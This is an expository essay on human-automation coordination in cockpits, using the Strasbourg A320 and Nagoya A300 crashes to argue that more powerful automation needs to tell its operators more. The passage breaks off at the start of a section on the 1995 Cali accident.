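# Human-automation coordination and why more powerful automation needs more communication

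## Roles, modes and coordination in supervised automation

Human-automation coordination is the work of keeping a person's actions and a machine's actions compatible when both affect the same task. Much of what researchers know about it comes from airline cockpits, where computers gradually took over most of the flying that pilots had done by hand. The pilots stayed on board as operators, who supervise an automated system and are responsible for the result. Operators have to know what the machine is doing even though they are not doing the work themselves. Some researchers have long argued that this gets harder as machines become able to act for longer, override their operators and change their own settings.

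Olson (2000), a US Air Force major, reviewed cockpit automation for the service's transport fleet in *Identifying and Mitigating the Risks of Cockpit Automation*. The review credited the new cockpits with saving fuel and removing the need for a navigator or flight engineer, and cited an accident rate below two per million departures. That rate, however, had barely changed in the previous fifteen years. Pilots now made fewer wrong control inputs but more often failed to intervene when needed.

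### Instructing an airliner

Pilots give instructions to an airliner of this generation mainly through the flight management computer and the autopilot's mode control panel, which Airbus calls the flight control unit. The flight management computer holds the route, a worldwide database of waypoints and approaches, and figures for fuel, wind and performance. Pilots use it for instructions that extend well into the flight, such as a change of route. They reach it through a keypad and a small screen that shows about a dozen lines at a time, with the rest on other menu pages. Pilots use the mode control panel for something the aircraft must do now, such as turning to a heading that a controller has just given. The panel is a strip of knobs, buttons and number windows for heading, speed, altitude and rate of climb or descent.

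A number in one of those windows has no effect until a pilot selects the mode that uses it. Olson explains that to fly a heading of 180 degrees, the pilot sets 180 in the window and then presses the knob to select the heading mode. Similarly, the autopilot follows the route and height profile stored in the flight management computer only after the pilots have selected the lateral and vertical navigation modes on the panel.

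Two screens show most of the feedback. The primary flight display shows the aircraft's attitude, speed, altitude and heading, with short labels for the active modes and targets such as the selected altitude. The navigation display shows the aircraft's position relative to its route. A separate screen shows engine information and alerts.

In what engineers call supervisory control, a person sets goals and monitors while a machine does the direct controlling. Olson follows the account of the engineer Thomas Sheridan, who divided the operator's part into five roles: planning, teaching, monitoring, intervening and learning. A single clearance from air traffic control can involve a crew in all five. For example, an aircraft may be descending to 20,000 feet when the controller clears it to continue down and cross a waypoint ahead at 12,000 feet.

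The crew first plans how to meet the restriction. They can enter it in the flight management computer and let the computer work out the descent, or set a rate of descent on the panel and judge the crossing themselves. They also decide what a good descent should look like so they can check the actual one against it later. Plans go wrong when pilots overlook something relevant, such as the weather, or misjudge how the automation will respond. Sometimes a pilot who learned the right procedure in training cannot recall it in flight, a problem psychologists call inert knowledge.

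Teaching means giving the machine its instructions. The crew choose to use the computer, enter 12,000 as the altitude restriction at the waypoint, and select the vertical navigation mode. In the system Olson describes, an aircraft in this mode descends only to the higher of the restriction in the computer and the altitude set in the panel's window. If the crew leave the old 20,000 in the window, the aircraft will level off at 20,000, even though every entry in the computer is correct.

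The crew then monitor, correcting small deviations and watching for large ones, mostly on the two main screens. According to Olson, pilots in highly automated cockpits had shifted from scanning the instruments generally to checking particular indications to confirm what they expected. This suits a descent that goes to plan, but it is a poor way to catch an unexpected event, such as levelling off 8,000 feet too high.

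A pilot who does notice must intervene, first working out why the aircraft has levelled off and then which control will correct it. Here, turning one knob is enough. Taking over by hand would also work, but in the most demanding instrument landings the required precision is beyond a human pilot, so the crew can correct a problem only by giving the automation better instructions. Afterwards, the crew learns from the event. If they understand the rule about the two altitudes, they will check the window next time, but if they conclude that the vertical navigation mode is unreliable, they will plan the next flight using a false belief.

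### Modes, and the crash near Strasbourg

A mode is a setting that determines how the automation interprets an input and what it controls. For example, a pocket calculator gives different answers for the sine of 30 depending on whether it is set to degrees or radians. An operator who has the wrong mode in mind can therefore press all the right keys and still get the wrong result.

An Airbus A320 of the French airline Air Inter flew into a mountain on its approach to Strasbourg on the evening of 20 January 1992, killing 87 of the 96 people on board. The fullest account is the Commission of Investigation's *Official Report into the accident on 20 January 1992 near Mont Sainte-Odile* (1993).

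The approach chart called for a descent slope of 5.5%. In his briefing the captain converted this to an angle of 3.3 degrees, the figure he had in mind when the descent began, although the exact conversion is about 3.1. The A320's autopilot could hold either a descent angle or a vertical speed, and pilots set both with the same knob and read both in the same window. Each click of the knob changed the setting by a tenth of a degree in one mode and by 100 feet per minute in the other. An entry of "33" could mean descending at 3.3 degrees, which is about 800 feet per minute at normal approach speed, or descending at 3,300 feet per minute, as the aircraft did.

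One button switched between two pairs of references, compass heading with vertical speed and track over the ground with descent angle. The designers had paired them so that a pilot would always work with a consistent set. The controller had been giving the crew headings to fly. Air Inter's procedure was to select the track-and-angle pair before the final turn, but the commission thought the captain might have delayed this because headings were easier to follow in the heading mode, which also used vertical speed. Neither pilot knew the A320 well. The captain had 162 hours on it and the co-pilot 61, and Air Inter crews seldom flew the kind of approach that called for the angle mode.

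The aircraft struck the mountain just under a minute after it began its descent. The vertical speed indicator went to the end of its scale, turned amber and stayed there. About half a minute into the descent, the captain noticed that the airspeed was too high and extended the airbrakes, which corrected the speed but not its cause. Both pilots were busy with the sideways alignment of the approach, and the co-pilot was still reporting how far they were from the correct bearing about fifteen seconds before impact.

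The Commission of Investigation never proved a scenario, but it rated two as "quite probable". In one, the captain believed that the angle mode was active, either because he had forgotten to switch or because he had pressed a similar button nearby that changes the altitude units. In the other, he knew that he was in the vertical speed mode and dialled the briefed number out of habit. Only the first scenario is a mode error in the strict sense, but the second also depended on the mode, because the panel accepted the same digits in both modes and interpreted them differently. The commission could not rule out a fault in the control unit, but considered it not very probable. Secondary accounts simplify this. Olson gives the intended angle as 3.0 degrees and treats the mode confusion as established.

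The commission also found that instructors had seen many errors of the same type during A320 training. Reported incidents suggested that in service such an error went unnoticed for some time about once every 100,000 flying hours, though the commission believed that the reporting system undercounted. The commission could not demonstrate that the layout of the controls had caused the accident, but it concluded that the design could have contributed, in a passage quoted on the Aviation Safety Network's *Accident Airbus A320-111 F-GGED, Monday 20 January 1992*. It recommended that Airbus show the target speed or angle on the primary flight display and make the units in the panel's window unambiguous.

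### Coordination and common ground

The captain and the autopilot each did something sensible with the number 33. The fault lay in the relation between the two actions, which is the subject of coordination theory. Malone and Crowston (1993), in *The Interdisciplinary Study of Coordination*, defined coordination as "managing dependencies between activities". They sorted dependencies into types, each with its usual remedies. For example, two activities may need the same scarce resource or have to happen at the same moment. Strasbourg closely fits another of their types, in which one party produces something that another must be able to use. The captain entered a number that the autopilot used, but the entry itself did not specify the unit. A common remedy for this type of dependency is a shared standard.

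Klein, Feltovich and colleagues (2004), in *Common Ground and Coordination in Joint Activity*, found this definition too narrow because it leaves out how the parties settle goals that interact and conflict. Malone and Crowston did allow for conflicting interests, which they counted as another thing for coordination to manage. Such conflicts matter in a cockpit. A machine's "goal" is only a target that its software steers towards, but the targets come from several sources. Pilots set most of them, designers build in others, such as a minimum and a maximum airspeed, and a data link may deliver more from the ground. Olson therefore treated detecting and resolving conflicts between the goals and actions of pilots and those of automated systems as part of human-machine coordination. This broader definition is more useful here because operators can know every target they have set and still encounter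 one that came from somewhere else.

People manage such dependencies by predicting one another. According to Klein and colleagues, they can do this because they have common ground, meaning shared knowledge, beliefs and assumptions that bear on the task. Partners bring some of it with them, such as training and conventions, and build some of it from what has happened so far and from the present state of the work. Common ground lets them say less, so a relay runner can call "stick" to the next runner without explaining that the baton is coming and that a hand should go out for it.

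Common ground also decays, and Klein and colleagues treat it as a continuing process of testing and repair. In one of their examples, a senior anaesthetist returns to an operating theatre, glances at the monitors and remarks that the patient's heart rate is high. By answering that this is better than a low one, the resident tells the senior doctor that the heart had slowed dangerously and that the fast rate resulted from the treatment. Klein and colleagues argue that partners in joint work have a tacit agreement, the Basic Compact, to try to be predictable, watch for misunderstandings and help repair them.

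The pilots on the Strasbourg flight made this kind of repair. During the descent towards the airport, the captain set his altimeter to the wrong pressure, and the co-pilot noticed and corrected it. On the final turn, the co-pilot told him twice that he was turning too tightly, and the captain agreed and selected a new heading. Then the captain entered 33, and the autopilot flew it. A co-pilot told the same number could have asked whether the captain meant degrees. He might also have remembered the briefing or wondered why anyone would descend towards high ground at four times the usual rate, but the autopilot had no means of doing any of this.

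Human partners also confirm that they have received a message. *Ten challenges for making automation a team player in joint human-agent activity*, a paper on what software agents would need in order to work with people, gives "roger that" as an example. The A320's panel echoed the captain's entry in a sense, since the digits appeared in the window. But he would have been looking for a 33 under either reading, so the echo gave him no reason to doubt the entry.

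Olson concluded that pilots carry the main responsibility for finding and resolving conflicts with their automation, because the cockpit systems of his time could do little to communicate or to infer what a pilot intended. The automation could do a small part of this work. For example, the A320's autopilot would have dropped the selected descent rate if the airspeed had passed 204 knots. But that limit protected against flying too fast, not too low, and the aircraft was flying at 190 knots when it hit the mountain.

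A human partner can repair a misunderstanding but often does not, and in this case the human pair failed too. The co-pilot had the same instruments and did not catch the descent. The crew left out the height checks at nine and seven miles from the beacon, and witnesses from earlier that day said the atmosphere was strained and the two men hardly spoke. Olson also reports that a second crew member catches relatively few errors, because both pilots tend to share the same picture of the situation.

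### Observability and directability

If the operator must do most of the repair, the machine's design can make that work easier or harder. *How to make automated systems team players* (Christoffersen and Woods, 2002) names two properties that designers should build in from the beginning.

Observability is how easily an operator can see what the automation is doing, what it will do next and when, in relation to the state of the process under control. Olson's review adds that the operator should also see why, because an operator who sees only the action may be unable to tell a fault from a target that someone else has set. Olson uses "low observability" for cases where the indications exist but take too much effort to find and interpret. At Strasbourg, for example, a label on the panel showed the active mode and the main display showed the rate of descent in amber, but the crew would have had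 to look away from the alignment problem, read the rate and compare it with a figure of about 800 that no instrument showed them.

Directability is how easily the operator can redirect the automation without abandoning it for manual control. It depends on how the operator can change what the automation is doing, whether they can change one part and leave the rest alone, and whether the change will take effect in time. The A320 did well by this measure, since turning the knob would have reduced the rate of descent. But Christoffersen and Woods speak of redirecting a machine when the operator recognises a need to intervene, and the crew did not recognise that need.

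In other cases the operator sees the problem but cannot find the right instruction. Olson and Nadine Sarter, a researcher on cockpit automation, surveyed pilots of highly automated airliners about times they had trouble overriding the automation. More than 75% of the problems involved reprogramming the automation rather than taking manual control.

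## Why more powerful automation needs more communication

The first autopilots did little more than hold a heading and an altitude, which pilots could check against the compass and altimeter and correct by hand. By the 1990s an airliner's computers could plan and fly a whole descent, and some researchers thought that crews needed more information from these systems than from the simple ones. Rogers (1995), in *Automation Promises and Concerns for Three Levels of Automation*, introduced a survey of 132 airline pilots by arguing that as automation gains complexity and authority, crews find it harder to keep track of, and crew and automation have more goals and intentions to coordinate. Woods and Sarter (1998), in *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents*, advised designers to make a machine easier to observe whenever they increase its autonomy, authority or complexity.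 Johnson and Vera (2019), in *No AI Is an Island*, argued that artificial intelligence systems have a greater need for the skills of working with people as they become more intelligent.

People usually buy automation so that they will have less to attend to, and a capable human assistant needs less supervision than a poor one. The claim therefore needs an argument, which has four premises:

1. A person remains responsible for the result and must sometimes redirect the machine.
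2. The machine will meet situations that its model of the world does not fit.
3. As autonomy, authority, complexity and coupling grow, the operator can infer less about the machine and has less chance to correct it afterwards.
4. What the operator needs to know and cannot infer, the machine must communicate.

A machine's model of the world covers what its designers assumed about its surroundings and what the operator wants. If all four premises are true, we should expect powerful automation to have more to communicate. But each premise faces an objection, and the objections narrow the claim.

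### The person who answers for the result

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) explained why automation tends to leave a person in charge and make that person's job harder. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, wrote mainly about industrial process plants. She used "irony" to mean a combination of circumstances that produces the opposite of what one would expect. Designers who think operators are unreliable try to remove them, but can automate only the tasks they know how to automate. The operator keeps the rest, an arbitrary collection that usually includes watching the automatic system and taking over when it goes wrong.

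Automation makes it harder for operators to take over control. An experienced operator changes a plant's output with a few well-timed actions, whereas an inexperienced one overshoots and makes the output swing around its target. Experienced operators lose this skill after a long period of only watching, and then have to take over just when the plant is behaving unusually. They also need a mental picture of the plant's current state. In manually controlled plants, some operators came to the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to build one, but an operator who takes over from an automatic system in a hurry does not have that time.

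Watching the automation is no easier. Bainbridge cited vigilance experiments in which even highly motivated people could keep their attention on a display for only about half an hour when little was happening. Alarms help, but someone has to notice when an alarm has failed. If the designers installed a computer because it could weigh more factors faster than a person, the operator cannot check its decisions as it makes them and can only judge whether they seem acceptable. Bainbridge called this an impossible task, since the designers had already found human judgement inadequate for those decisions. If operators must follow the details, she argued, the computer has to make decisions by methods and at a pace that a person can follow, even if another method would be technically more efficient.

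Researchers still return to the paper. Baxter, Rooksby and colleagues (2012), in *The ironies of automation... still going strong at 30?*, examined case studies from three fields to find where the ironies persisted. Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of 'human factors'*, applied the idea to their own discipline's reliance on training, procedures, design and automation. They use "irony" to mean a solution that makes a problem bigger.

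In *The "Problem" of Automation*, Norman (1989) blamed most of the trouble with automation on poor feedback. But he accepted that equipment which never failed and could handle every possible situation would need no operator, and therefore no feedback.

A passenger elevator has plenty of autonomy and authority but communicates very little. It selects which calls to answer, runs for months without new instructions and keeps its doors shut between floors whatever button a passenger presses. Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, in *Coactive Design*, use it to illustrate how people keep track of something they depend on. People waiting can watch the doors, or rely on a lit arrow or a bell. This is enough because passengers have a simple goal and no responsibility for the machine. The shaft also prevents most of the situations that designers might fail to foresee, and stopping is nearly always safe.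 Bainbridge similarly noted that an industrial process can shut down automatically where doing so is simple and cheap, but an aircraft in the air has to be stabilised.

When an elevator sticks between floors, the people inside want to know whether help is coming, and the mechanic needs to know what failed. Elevators no longer have attendants, but the owner and the maintenance company are still responsible for what happens. They seldom need information from the elevator, but when they do, they need a lot of it.

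Johnson and Vera argue that machines rarely replace people outright. Airline pilots still set the flight plan, decide whether an automatic landing is appropriate and deal with air traffic control. Johnson and Vera cite a 2013 study in which commercial pilots reported resolving a safety-critical situation on one flight in five. They also mention that the US Department of Defense found its operating costs went up when it invested in autonomy. Neither point proves that people will always be necessary, and the pilots' reports cannot show what the automation would have done without them. The premise holds for a particular machine only as long as someone answers for its results and may have to step in.

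### Situations the designers did not foresee

Good design can reduce the number of situations in which a pilot has a legitimate reason to override the automation, but according to Olson, designers cannot anticipate them all. Norman thought that people in any complex environment should count on unexpected events, since only the type of event is hard to predict.

As automation improves, failures become rarer but harder for operators to catch. Norman accepted that accident rates had fallen as automation spread. In a later essay on automated cars, he recalled his argument that automation is most dangerous when it is "mostly there", because its supervisors become complacent. Johnson and Vera give figures for self-driving cars in 2017, when the best company's safety drivers had to prevent an accident about once every 50,000 miles. An owner who drove such a car 12,500 miles a year would have had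 to step in about once in four years, without knowing when. Those figures are old, but any improvement short of perfection would lengthen the time between interventions.

Better automation can also make failures harder to notice. Bainbridge warned that automatic control "camouflages" a developing failure by correcting for it, so operators see no trend until the system is beyond control.

A machine that never fails at its task can still lack a relevant fact, such as what its human partner is about to do. Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2012) tested this in *Autonomy and Interdependence in Human-Agent-Robot Teams*, where 24 participants each played a computer game with a software agent. The pair had to collect coloured blocks from nine rooms and deliver them in a set order. They couldn't see each other, and each could see only the blocks in the room they were in. The researchers programmed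 the agent to carry out its tasks perfectly and remember everything it had seen.

Each participant played at four levels of autonomy. At the lowest, the participant commanded every step, such as entering a room or picking up a block. The second level combined some of these steps. At the third, the participant could tell the agent to find a colour, and the agent chose where to search. At the highest, the participant gave a single command for the whole goal, and the agent chose which block to look for or deliver. The agent reported only that it had completed a task.

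As autonomy rose, participants gave fewer commands and found the agent less demanding to work with, but they also reported being less aware of what it was doing and would do next. At the highest level, the participant and agent spent the most time holding blocks of the same colour, which was wasted effort, and the agent most often got in the participant's way at a door. Five of the ten blocks that players lost or delivered in the wrong order were at this level. Only 17% of participants thought the most autonomous agent had made the best team, compared with 63% for the agent one level below.

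The evidence on speed is weaker. Average completion times stopped improving and began to worsen as autonomy increased, but the differences were not statistically significant. The researchers note that the highest level was not the fastest for 83% of participants, but with four levels, chance alone would give 75%. They also deliberately excluded communication about plans or the location of blocks, so the experiment measured the harm from this lack of communication as autonomy grew but did not test whether more messages would have prevented it.

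### What the operator can no longer infer

Olson lists autonomy, authority, complexity, coupling and low observability among the features of modern automation that contribute to breakdowns in coordination. Designers can correct low observability, but they have less power to limit the effects of the other four. Each of those four deprives the operator of something different, so each calls for a different message.

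Autonomy increases the delay between an instruction and its effect. A pilot flying by hand sees the result of a wrong movement almost at once, but one who enters the wrong waypoint before taxiing may see no effect for hours. Olson notes that people become less likely to detect an error as the delay grows, partly because they forget what they entered. On a long flight, relief pilots may be supervising an aircraft that is following someone else's instructions. The crew therefore needs to see which earlier instructions are still in force and when the next one will take effect.

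When automation has the authority to block an operator's actions, the operator may be unable to correct it after it has acted. Software may prevent a pilot from exceeding a speed limit, for example, or may lock out the pilot's trim control, which helps to hold the nose up or down, while the autopilot is engaged. Such limits are often there for safety, but they can create what researchers call the responsibility-authority double bind, in which the operator is responsible for the system but lacks the authority to take every necessary action. The pilot in command is legally and morally responsible for the flight even when the automation cannot be overridden. Pilots who cannot intervene afterwards have to anticipate the conflict, which Olson thought they could not always do. They need advance notice of what the machine will block and how close the flight is to that point. A message that appears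 only when the machine blocks them comes too late for them to avoid the conflict.

Operators can also lose authority even when nothing physically locks them out. Olson describes a study of a complex flight-planning aid in which pilots often followed risky suggestions when the aid did not account for where hazardous weather was heading. The pilots were free to reject these suggestions, but that freedom is of little use to someone who cannot judge the reasoning behind them. The pilots needed to know about the omission.

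Information alone does not resolve the double bind. Woods and Sarter warn that operators who can see a machine's reasoning but cannot direct it may recognise a bad solution and have no remedy except taking over completely. They would then have to deal with a deteriorating situation without the machine's help.

Complex systems are harder for operators to predict because they have more components and make more calculations than an operator can keep in mind. Experience does not steadily make up for this. In his doctoral research, Olson found that pilots with 600 to 1,500 hours on their aircraft were the least likely to notice when a system for handling digital messages from air traffic controllers behaved inappropriately. He suggested that they had forgotten some of their initial training and did not yet have enough experience to compensate. Operators who cannot work out a machine's behaviour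 from its rules need to see why it takes an action and what will result.

Coupling spreads the effects of a single input. Olson's diagram of a flight management computer shows it connected to fourteen other systems and sources of data, including the autopilot, the fuel system and a clock. In some of these computers, changing the landing runway also deletes the altitude restrictions stored for the descent. The designers assumed that a new runway often means landing in the opposite direction, which requires a new descent profile. But a controller who moves an aircraft to a parallel runway expects the old restrictions to still apply. Pilots who look only for the change they asked for often miss the deletion, so they need to see everything else that their entry has altered.

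Few operators want to know everything, however, and a good design can safely hide a great deal. An automatic gearbox is complicated and changes gear many times on a journey without the driver's involvement. Most drivers do not know which gear they are in and do not need to. They can hear the engine and feel the car accelerate, and they can adjust the pedal if the result is wrong. But they must know whether they have selected drive or reverse, because the same pedal then moves the car in opposite directions. The gear also matters on a long, steep descent, where the driver may want a low one so that the engine holds the car back.

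Cockpit automation can bring a similar benefit. Olson cites research suggesting that pilots freed from the details of control may become more aware of their general route and the hazards along it. The third premise is therefore too broad if it treats all complexity alike. Designers can safely hide a detail if it would never change what the operator should do. They can list nearly all the situations in which a gearbox detail would matter, but foreseeing every such situation for an aircraft is harder. Bainbridge saw the same difficulty in displays, since a layout that is ideal for normal conditions may hide the start of abnormal ones.

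### The silent autopilot

Donald Norman, then a cognitive scientist at the University of California, San Diego, argued for more communication by comparing a captain who engages the autopilot with one who asks the first officer to fly by hand. For the captain, the flying has become automatic in both cases.

Suppose an engine slowly loses power or fuel leaks from one wing, as happened in two incidents that Norman describes. An autopilot corrects for the growing imbalance, and the crew notice only by chance. If the autopilot reaches its limit, they have to take over a problem they have not been following. A first officer making the same corrections, even without knowing what was wrong, would probably say something like "I seem to be correcting this thing more and more", and the captain would start looking for the cause.

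The crews in these incidents could technically have seen that a control wheel had turned, because their autopilots moved the same wheels that the pilots used. But while Norman was writing the paper, he took part in an informal re-enactment of the fuel leak in a NASA simulator, and the second officer failed to notice the wheel even though he had read the report of the original incident. Designers therefore have a poor reason for leaving information out of an automated system's feedback if their only reason is that an operator could in principle infer it.

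Norman's comparison is a thought experiment, which he planned to follow with a formal study. Human crews can also fail to catch a problem, as the crew at Strasbourg did. Norman cites a United Airlines simulator study in which captains pretended to become incapacitated during an approach. A quarter of the simulated aircraft hit the ground, and the other crew members took between 30 seconds and four minutes to recognise and correct the problem. He uses this as evidence that the danger lies in a lack of feedback and interaction, with or without automation.

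Norman thought designers left out feedback partly because the automation itself does not need it. Once an autopilot holds the aircraft steady, its designer has finished the job as specified. He concluded that the automation of his day was, in a sense, not powerful enough, because it could fly the aircraft but could not detect that its own corrections had become abnormal and alert the crew. A competent programmer could write a warning for any particular case, such as a growing rudder correction, but nobody knew how to write one for abnormal situations in general. On this account, controlling an aircraft and keeping its crew informed are separate abilities, and problems arise when engineers improve the first without the second.

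Messages take up attention, though. Norman conceded that existing attempts at feedback often irritated people as much as they informed them, like a nagging "back-seat driver". Woods and Sarter thought that a sound every time the autopilot adjusts the trim might well be too much. Bainbridge mentioned a study in which operators performed worse with a computer's help, because they made the decisions anyway and then had to check the computer's.

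Woods and Sarter describe an "escalation principle", by which people have to process and communicate more information as a situation becomes more unusual or moves faster. Operators therefore need the most from their automation when they have the least attention to spare. Automation that is hard to work with adds to their load at the same time.

This objection defeats the fourth premise as it stands, because nobody could use a machine that reported everything the operator might need but could not infer. The premise should cover only information that could change the operator's decision while there is still time to act on it. In some cases even that is too much to absorb, and designers need another solution, such as giving the machine less authority or having it stop safely on its own. Bainbridge thought only a reliable automatic response would work for failures that develop within a few seconds.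 She wrote that if engineers could not provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, they should not build the process.

### Autonomy or interdependence

In *Coactive Design*, Johnson and colleagues trace the need to coordinate to interdependence, meaning that what one party does depends on what another does. Their account suggests that the four premises start in the wrong place. Johnson and Vera give the example of a piece of music that can be played as a solo or a duet. The notes are the same, but only the duet requires the players to coordinate. A soloist does not acquire that need by becoming a better musician, so on this view a machine's ability to work alone does not create the need to communicate.

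Johnson and colleagues also divide autonomy into self-sufficiency, the ability to do a task without help, and self-directedness, freedom from outside control. A machine can have much of one and little of the other, and a designer cannot judge from either how well the machine can support people who depend on it. Some of that dependence is "soft", meaning that the work can proceed without a piece of information, such as a warning or a message that someone is running late, but might go differently with it.

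Johnson and colleagues tried out the idea in a pilot study using an earlier version of the block-collecting game. Twelve people played in teams of two to eight, with no software agents, and could talk freely. When the required order of colours became more complex, the players made more attempts to coordinate. About 60% of what they said was progress updates and information about where blocks were, and they could have finished without much of it. Johnson and colleagues call these results too early to be conclusive. But the players' autonomy did not change between the easier and harder sequences, so it cannot explain the extra communication.

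They are right that autonomy alone does not create the need for communication. But supervisory control always involves some interdependence, because the person who answers for a result depends on the machine that produces it. The machine's power then affects how much of its work that person can follow unaided. In the later experiment with the software agent, the researchers kept the task the same and varied only the agent's autonomy, yet the participants' awareness fell. At the highest level of autonomy, the agent chose which block to fetch. This increased the need for communication because the participant's own best choice now depended on a decision that the participant could not see.

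### Contacts and facts

So far, "more communication" could mean more in each exchange or more in total. The calculation below uses invented numbers to show how the two can differ. In it, a contact is an occasion when a pilot checks the aircraft or gives it an input, and a fact is one thing the pilot must know to do so correctly.

| Way of flying | Contacts per hour | Facts per contact | Facts per hour |
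|---|---|---|---|
| By hand | 600 | 1 | 600 |
| With autopilot modes | 20 | 6 | 120 |
| With a programmed route | 3 | 50 | 150 |

A pilot flying by hand makes a small correction every six seconds and needs one fact for each, such as whether the nose is slightly low. With autopilot modes, the pilot acts every three minutes but has to know more, including which modes are active, their targets and which mode will take over next. With a programmed route, the pilot interacts with the automation only three times an hour, but each time has to know the waypoints ahead, the altitude restrictions and what else a change would alter.

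The number of facts needed per contact rises from 1 to 6 to 50, while the hourly total falls from 600 to 120 and then rises to 150. That last rise depends on the numbers chosen. If the programmed route needed 40 facts per contact, its hourly total would be 120, the same as for the modes. If it needed 30, its total would be 90, and the totals would fall at every step.

The hourly total also doesn't show how unevenly the work is spread. In hand flying, six hundred facts an hour is a steady ten a minute. If a new clearance gives the pilot one minute to deal with the route, fifty facts in that minute is five times the pace of hand flying, even though the hourly total is only a quarter as large.

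The software-agent experiment offers a rough parallel. As autonomy rose, participants gave fewer commands but understood less of what the agent was doing, which shows that an operator's workload and understanding can fall together. Johnson and colleagues counted commands and collected ratings but did not measure how many facts a participant needed, so their results do not establish how much communication was required in total.

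More powerful automation therefore does not always need more communication in total, and the elevator is a counterexample. But some operators are responsible for a result they can still influence, and depend on the machine's decisions. If more power makes those decisions harder for them to see or undo, they need to learn more from the machine each time they interact with it. Whether total communication also rises depends on how much less often they interact.

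## What automated systems fail to tell their operators

Olson found that research on cockpit automation describes four recurring communication failures. Automated systems cannot sense their operators' goals, and they often do not make their own goals clear. They carry out ambiguous instructions without asking what the operator meant. They also give little warning when they are near the limits of their abilities. Olson illustrates each failure with an example, and three of the examples are accidents or near-disasters. The official reports on two of these, at Nagoya and Cali, give far more detail than his summaries, and that detail changes what the automation would have needed to tell the pilots.

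### Altitude limits that disappear

When a pilot changes the landing runway on a Boeing 757, the flight management computer deletes the stored altitude restrictions. Olson says that many other Boeing aircraft do the same. Suppose a 757 has to cross a waypoint at 12,000 feet when the controller moves it to a parallel runway. The display shows the new runway and a route to it, so the pilots carry on, but the computer is no longer set to cross the waypoint at 12,000 feet.

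A first officer who heard the controller's call would know that the aircraft was only switching to a parallel runway. The computer receives only the new runway. Its designers could have made it compare the two runways' directions and keep the limits when they match, but this would still be a guess, though a better one, because a controller can cancel a restriction without changing the runway's direction or repeat one after changing it.

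The most useful message would come after the pilot selects the runway and before the change takes effect. It would list the limits the computer is about to delete and let the pilot choose whether to keep them, so the computer would not have to infer the pilot's intent. This is the easiest of the failures to repair with a message, because nothing has happened yet and the pilot is already looking at the right screen.

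The pilot would still have to take in the question. In a simulator study from Olson's doctoral research, nearly a quarter of the pilots who opened the page with the information needed to detect an error still missed it. The page was full of similar-looking numbers. Runway changes also tend to come during the approach, when pilots are busiest. Olson notes that cockpit automation reduces work during the cruise, when there is little to do, and adds work during departure and arrival, a pattern researchers call "clumsy automation".

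### Nagoya, 1994

On 26 April 1994, the first officer of a China Airlines Airbus A300 was flying the approach to Nagoya, Japan, by hand. At about 1,070 feet he accidentally triggered the go lever, which pilots use to abandon a landing and climb away. The aircraft crashed 100 seconds later, killing 264 of the 271 people on board.

The *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (1996) from Japan's Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission reconstructs the flight almost second by second. The go lever sat just below the thrust lever knobs, and pilots moved it in the same direction their fingers moved when gripping the knobs. The commission thought this layout had contributed to the slip.

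The lever put the aircraft's flight guidance into go-around mode. Thrust increased, and the aircraft levelled off above its descent path. The captain noticed within about five seconds, told the first officer he had triggered the lever, and told him to disengage it. Eight seconds later, one of the pilots switched on both autopilots, probably to help return to the descent path. Neither pilot mentioned this on the voice recording, and the commission could not establish which of them did it. The go-around mode was still active, so the autopilots tried to climb.

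The first officer was meanwhile pushing the control wheel forward to descend. The wheel moved the elevators, hinged surfaces at the back of the tail. The autopilot could also tilt the horizontal stabilizer, the much larger surface that holds the elevators. Pushing on the wheel moved the elevators but left the autopilot in control of the stabilizer. In this sense, as Olson writes, the pilots could not override the autopilot by pushing against it. As the first officer pushed the nose down, the autopilot tilted the stabilizer to raise it, from 5.3 degrees to 12.3 degrees, close to the limit, in about 18 seconds. At first the two effects roughly cancelled out, so the aircraft's path did not reveal the conflict.

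Olson uses Nagoya as an example of automation that does not communicate its goals, but the crew lacked information less about the autopilot's goal than about what it was doing to reach it. They knew which mode they were in, because the captain read it from the display and told the first officer twice, 25 and 40 seconds after the slip, that the aircraft was in go-around mode. They apparently did not know how to leave it. The commission inferred that they had tried to select the landing mode directly, which had no effect because they first had to choose other modes for both the horizontal and the vertical path. The manual did not explain this procedure clearly. The crew also did not realise that the stabilizer was moving against their inputs.

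The cockpit had two stabilizer position indicators and two striped wheels that turned as the stabilizer moved. All of them were on the pedestal between the pilots, who were looking elsewhere in a dark cockpit. Airbus had originally included a sound, the "whooler", that played when the stabilizer moved in both manual and automatic flight. The British aviation regulator asked Airbus to reduce it during automatic landings, when it sounded too often. Airbus silenced it whenever an autopilot was flying the aircraft.

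The regulator had a point, since Woods and Sarter also doubted that pilots would want a sound for every small adjustment. But an alert could have sounded only when the autopilot was trimming the aircraft one way while a pilot pushed the other way, which would seldom happen in normal flight. At Nagoya it would have been most useful in the first few seconds after the autopilots came on, before the stabilizer had moved far. The commission thought a continuous warning would have led the crew to notice the change or suspect a fault, although it did not test this.

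A later message would have been less likely to work. The first officer disconnected the autopilots 44 seconds after his slip, but the stabilizer stayed where it was, and he told the captain that he still could not push the nose down. The crew could now have moved the stabilizer back with the trim switch on the control wheel. The first officer had already tried that switch three times while the autopilots were on, when it had no effect. The message would have had to include both the fact that the stabilizer was almost fully nose-up and the fact that the switch now worked.

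About eight seconds later, the automatic stall protection increased the thrust, which pushed the nose up further. The captain took over and pushed the wheel fully forward. "What's the matter with this?" he asked. He then decided to abandon the landing and added more thrust. The nose rose to more than 52 degrees above the horizon, and the aircraft stalled with little height left to recover.

Airbus already had a remedy that did not rely on the crew understanding any of this. After similar incidents in 1985, 1989 and 1991, it had developed a change that disconnected the autopilot in go-around mode if a pilot pushed or pulled with more than 15 kilograms of force. Airbus offered it to airlines in June 1993 as "recommended" rather than "mandatory". China Airlines decided to install it when the flight control computers next needed repair, and had not yet done so on this aircraft. The Aircraft Accident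 Investigation Commission believed that the change would have prevented the dangerous stabilizer position. The change worked by taking authority away from the autopilot, but only above 400 feet, so pilots of modified aircraft could still get into the same conflict below that height.

### Cali, 1995

American Airlines Flight 965, a Boeing 757 from Miami, was descending towards Cali in Colombia on the night of 20 December 1995. Cali's airport lies in a long valley between mountains that rise to 14,000 feet, and its controllers had no radar. The *AA965 Cali Accident Report* (1996), published by Colombia's aviation authority, Aeronautica Civil, describes how two instructions to the flight management computer confused the crew.

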